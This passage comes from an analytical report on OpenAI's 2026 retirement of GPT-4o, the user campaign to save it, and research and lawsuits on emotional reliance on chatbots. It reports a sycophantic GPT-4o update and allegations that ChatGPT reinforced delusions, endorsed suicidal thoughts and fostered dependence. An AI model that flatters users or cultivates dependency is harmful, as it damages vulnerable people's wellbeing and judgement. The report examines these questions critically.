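Age checks could keep minors out of an adult mode, but they could not identify which adults would become dependent on it. Altman had said that subtle cases like this worried him most. OpenAI had announced the feature before it had research on this risk.

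### The retirement of 13 February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that the newer models offered what GPT-4o's users had asked for, that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August, but OpenAI gave individual subscribers 15 days. Developers got 91 days. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told them on 18 November 2025 that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, the version of the model tuned for chat, from the API on 17 February 2026. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks after individual subscribers lost it. OpenAI gave the most time to organisations that had built something on the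 model and the least to individuals, including those with a relational attachment to it. This matches Altman's August post, in which he apologised for the disruption to workflows.

Campaigners also say that in a livestream on 29 October 2025, Altman said OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o" and answered "Yes" when asked whether adults would get the older models back without routing. They accuse him of saying this to keep subscribers through the holidays when he already intended to retire the model. They offer no direct evidence of his intentions, and OpenAI could have had no plans in October but made some by January. Still, a subscriber who heard those answers could fairly have expected more than 15 days' warning.

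The 0.1% figure drew almost as much anger as the date. OpenAI presented it as a share of users, but free users had been unable to select GPT-4o since August. If a fraction *p* of users pay, the share among paying users is 0.1% divided by *p*. OpenAI did not give *p* in its announcement, so the table uses 5% and 10% as examples, with two estimates of the total number of users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) assumed 100 million daily users in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, and the campaign's press release used a total of about 800 million.

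| Total number of users | People choosing GPT-4o each day | Share of paying users, if 5% pay | Share of paying users, if 10% pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100,000 | 2% | 1% |
| 800 million | 800,000 | 2% | 1% |

The number of people affected depends on the total number of users, but the share of eligible users who chose GPT-4o depends only on what percentage of users pay. In these examples, that share was ten to twenty times the official figure. Even so, at least 98% of paying users did not choose GPT-4o on a typical day.

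Even the corrected share may be too low. According to *Save GPT-4o*, a petition from February 2026, ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 models for months, so they had to change back manually. A daily count also leaves out anyone who used GPT-4o once or twice a week. All users are the right denominator for deciding whether a model is worth maintaining, because OpenAI needs to know how much of its service depends on it. But a share of all users doesn't show how many people preferred GPT-4o when they had the choice, and no percentage measures how much those people stood to lose.

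Altman said little in public about the retirement during those two weeks. When he appeared on the TBPN podcast on 6 February, thousands of messages about GPT-4o filled the chat. He did not address them directly, but said relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more" and no longer an abstract concept. Campaigners took him to be describing them as a danger.

One OpenAI researcher had already said something similar. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* describes his view that the passion of the campaign was evidence of a problem, because a model that catered so well to people's preferences had led them to resist its retirement. But people also campaign to save libraries and bus routes, and a campaign shows only that its members value something, not whether it is good for them.

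### Keep4o since the retirement

Users again wrote of grief when the model disappeared. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* records accusations that OpenAI was hypocritical to speak of protecting mental well-being when it had left many people distraught. Some users had prepared by building their own versions of GPT-4o through the API, where dated versions of the model remained available. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco with placards and hundreds of paper cranes.

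*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), followed the campaign into the autumn. By 11 October 2026, the main petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures. Most of the growth came after the retirement announcement. Another petition, *Save GPT-4o*, which asked OpenAI to release the model to the public, had 472. Most supporters apparently wanted their old app back, and few wanted to run a model themselves.

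The active campaigners have shifted their efforts to the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could run GPT-4o without OpenAI. In late July, a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights group, asked for the weights of the March 2025 version under a licence that allows almost any use. It argued that OpenAI's 2024 safety report had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. On 7 October, a campaigner known as BlueBeba proposed a general policy of archiving retired models, under which OpenAI would release the finished model but keep its training data and methods secret.

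The safety argument has a gap because those three ratings do not measure a model's effect on a lonely or deluded user, which is the main worry about GPT-4o. They also date from 2024, and the version the coalition wants includes one of the updates that Altman called sycophantic. If the weights were public, OpenAI could no longer route anyone's messages or withdraw the model again. That loss of control appeals to campaigners, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to refuse.

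If OpenAI says no, the coalition wants it at least to promise publicly not to delete the model. QbitAI reported in October that OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners' demands. The company had meanwhile scheduled the oldest version in the API, from the model's launch, to shut down on 23 October 2026.

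## Whether reliance harms users, and how designers should treat it

Altman proposed judging reliance on ChatGPT by whether people grow more satisfied with their lives over the years, but the main experiments so far have lasted a month or less. One of the first used GPT-4o, and OpenAI helped run it.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies of early 2025

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,076 users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in November 2024. Of these, 1,743 were "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day. The other 2,333 came from a random sample. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, though only a minority of either group did. They also reported slightly more distress at changes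 to the model's voice or personality. OpenAI therefore had some warning, nine months before it removed GPT-4o, that such changes upset people. Respondents chose to answer a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, so they may not represent users in general.

In the accompanying trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They assigned each person at random to text, a neutral voice or an expressive, "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to discuss a set personal question each day, a set impersonal one, or anything the person liked.

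On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays. People who talked to GPT-4o for longer each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely or dependent each person had been at the start.

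The link with heavy use does not show that GPT-4o caused the harm, because participants decided for themselves how long to talk. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 to nearly 28. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to the chatbot for twenty minutes a night and finish the month lonelier than he began. His starting score could not account for this, because it was recorded before the break-up. The chatbot might have kept him from calling his friends or been the only thing that helped.

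The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, but they do not show an obvious cause of harm. At equal lengths of use, people who used either voice were less dependent than people who used text. However, the engaging voice also led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), which might itself foster dependence, and a comparison at equal lengths of use leaves out that effect. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence, which suggests that people can come to need a chatbot without confiding in it.

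### Trials that changed the chatbot or took it away

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) directly varied a chatbot's warmth. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that made it seek a relationship with the user, for example by claiming feelings or showing personal interest. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and participants had a short conversation with it every weekday for four weeks.

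At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet people who used the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Warmth made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of all participants as showing signs of dependence, meaning that they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. This statistical profile is not a diagnosis, but it helps explain how the training behind GPT-4o could go wrong. A company that trains on people's immediate reactions will overestimate how much they will like a warm model a month later.

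In another trial, Zhao and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half of them for fourteen days and half for one. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and saw more people in person, but their mood did not measurably improve. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial. Most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some said they had started asking family or colleagues for help instead. The benefit was greater for people who had had an account longer, but it did not depend on how much they used ChatGPT each day.

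This is better evidence of cause than the link with heavy use, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected how they described their loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who regarded GPT-4o as a partner would probably have refused.

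The longest study of people who use chatbots as companions, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is observational. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed deeply engaged with their chatbots had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. The study measured in-person contact and final well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness may instead have led people to withdraw.

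Companion chatbots can also relieve loneliness. The 2026 review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes experiments in which talking to one eased loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting daily with a chatbot helped less than texting with a randomly chosen peer. Whether a companion does someone good therefore depends partly on whether they would otherwise spend that time alone or with friends.

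These trials are also too small to detect rare but serious harm. The average effect could be close to zero even if a few people were greatly harmed. If a warm chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would include 0.2 such cases on average.

### How OpenAI counted emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) defined emotional reliance as a concerning pattern of use, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened attachment. Altman had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users (Tech.eu, 2025, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*), so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million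 people. The share fits his earlier estimate that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT.

The estimate is fragile because, as with routing, false alarms can outnumber true cases when a condition is rare. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 100,000 users, 150 are reliant. A test that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 135 of them, along with about 1,000 users who are not reliant. If the company counted the flags, it would report a rate of about 1.13%, more than seven times the true rate of 0.15%.

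It can correct for this if it knows how often the test errs. If *q* is the share of users the test flags, *s* the share of true cases it catches and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags, then:

true rate = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With *q* = 1.13%, *s* = 90% and *f* = 1%, the formula gives 0.15%. But if the company mistakenly believes *f* is 0.9%, it will report 0.26%, and if it believes *f* is 1.1%, it will report 0.04%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in *f* can almost double the estimate or cut it by three quarters. OpenAI acknowledged the general problem and warned that its estimates might change materially, but did not publish its system's error rates.

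The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's 0.15% figure as evidence that some users have developed, or risk developing, "pathological" dependence, which it describes as including intense craving and self-deception. OpenAI had used a much looser standard, counting possible signs of attachment in conversations.

OpenAI also asked clinicians to grade answers to conversations that suggested emotional reliance. Across 507 answers, they found 42% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This is a relative reduction, so the rate could have fallen from 50% to 29% or from 10% to 5.8%. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so both models would do better in ordinary use.

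The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time across OpenAI's mental health categories. How much that exceeds chance depends on how often they approved of an answer. Two people who each approved of half the answers at random would agree 50% of the time, but if each approved of 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time. Without the approval rate, it is hard to tell whether the clinicians shared a clear idea of a good answer.

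### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

In February 2026, a California court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and that it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the cases in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' summary of eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

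In its November 2025 answer to the family of Adam Raine, who was 16, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for allegedly claiming that harmful products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and build dependency. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. The April 2025 update supports part of this argument, since OpenAI released it based on user data despite testers' doubts. But releasing a model that people prefer doesn't prove an intent to make them dependent, so the states would need further evidence.

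San Francisco had 33 coordinated cases by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. OpenAI also failed to stop a separate suit over a murder-suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The claim that GPT-4o's design caused these deaths remains an allegation, because allowing a case to continue does not establish that its claims are true.

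### Whether GPT-4o's successors lost empathy

Many campaigners said that the newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* with 14 scripted conversations, including ones with a grieving user, a lonely retiree and a teenager looking for an AI friend. They ran each conversation five times with each of three models: GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5. An automated judge then scored all 2,100 replies out of 10.

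| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. The other two differences are much clearer: the newest model was better at noticing danger but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. Some serious lapses don't show up in the averages. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

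Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handle risk for a loss of empathy. Their evidence that the models changed is stronger than their evidence that users were mistaken. The judge that scored the models was a product of Michael Keeman's company, and no human clinician checked its scores. Every model scored close to 9 for empathy, which left little room for a difference to appear. The judge also measured empathy as recognising and validating feelings, so a model could score well without GPT-4o's humour, playfulness or familiar turns of phrase. The scripted user had no history with the model, and the test did not include the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o.

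A simpler explanation for part of the coldness may be that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to encourage real-world connection when a user seems emotionally reliant. In one of OpenAI's sample answers, a user likes talking to AI more than to people, and the model replies that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". The clinicians grade this kind of answer favourably, but a person who regards the chatbot as a partner would probably take it as a rejection. A reply that OpenAI's tests correctly count as an improvement can therefore also be a real loss to the user.

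### Limits on warmth, memory and flattery

Some researchers think a chatbot should discourage attachment. Fang and colleagues suggest that it could become more distant as someone uses it more, and encourage that person to spend time with other people. Critics consider these limits paternalistic towards adults who benefit from attachment, and many posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI describe such benefits.

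The case for limits is strongest for flattery. A user who asks whether a business plan is good wants an honest answer. Limiting flattery overrides only the wishes of people who knowingly ask for praise, and a company could let them opt in to flattery.

Limiting warmth is harder to justify. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot and less attached to a very warm one, so a company that toned down an effusive model could make people more attached. Distance also has risks, since among heavy users in Fang and colleagues' trial, those using the neutral voice had more problematic use and less contact with other people than those using text. However, Kirk and colleagues found that people came to like the cold versions better over the month, which weakens the claim that a cooler chatbot must leave users dissatisfied, although their participants had not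 first lost a warmer companion, as GPT-4o's users had.

The evidence that memory harms users is weaker still. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that could draw on earlier conversations. These participants noticed the difference and saw the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, but memory had little effect on attachment and none on well-being. Four weeks of short conversations may be too brief a test, because GPT-4o's users had built up months of shared history. Still, a general limit on memory would certainly make chatbots less useful, including to people who use them for work, to prevent a harm that this trial did not find.

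The paternalism objection also has limits, because it assumes that people can judge the effect on themselves. Dependence can develop without their noticing, as Altman acknowledges in his own test. A company could respond without deciding for them by letting adults choose a warm style, showing them how much time they spend with the chatbot and asking occasionally whether they want to cut down. These measures would not help people in a delusional state, whose judgement is impaired, so there is a better case for overriding their choices than for overriding everyone's.

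Two state laws on companion chatbots mostly require disclosure and crisis procedures. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over time, which plausibly includes ChatGPT. As enacted, it requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it is human. New York's law, in force since November 2025, has similar requirements but covers systems designed to simulate a human relationship. OpenAI could dispute that this describes ChatGPT, which it maintains "isn’t designed to replace or mimic human relationships". As enacted, neither law bans warmth or memory in chatbots for adults, or requires companies to give notice before withdrawing a model.

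### How to withdraw a model

Longer notice is the easiest improvement. It gives people time to move their work, save their conversations and say goodbye. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants said goodbye to their chatbot, although it took extra time. Their sadness at parting had risen in the last week, when they knew they would lose it. Notice therefore doesn't prevent grief, and may bring some of it forward, but it does prevent a shock like that of August 2025. Keeman and Keeman also propose testing psychological safety before each replacement, so that the company can tell users what will change.

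Continued access would help attached users most, but it is also the most expensive option. A company has to reserve computing power for the old model and keep its safeguards up to date. Anthropic wrote in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Attached subscribers might gladly pay, but the company would then profit from their attachment. Continued access would also be less safe, because people in distress would keep using a model that, by Keeman and Keeman's scores, more often misses a crisis.

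If users could export a companion's history, saved memories and instructions, they could take the companion to another service. Some members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI already do this by hand. Offering an export would take modest technical work, but the files would hold intimate details about users and the people they talk about, and another company might protect those details less well. An export would do little for users who, like the owner of Rui, believe that the companion exists only in GPT-4o.

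Only GPT-4o's weights would satisfy them. Storing the weights costs little. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but even a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. OpenAI could make the same promise and keep control of GPT-4o, which it could not do if it published the weights. Users still could not talk to the model now, but OpenAI could restore it later, whereas deleting the weights would be permanent.
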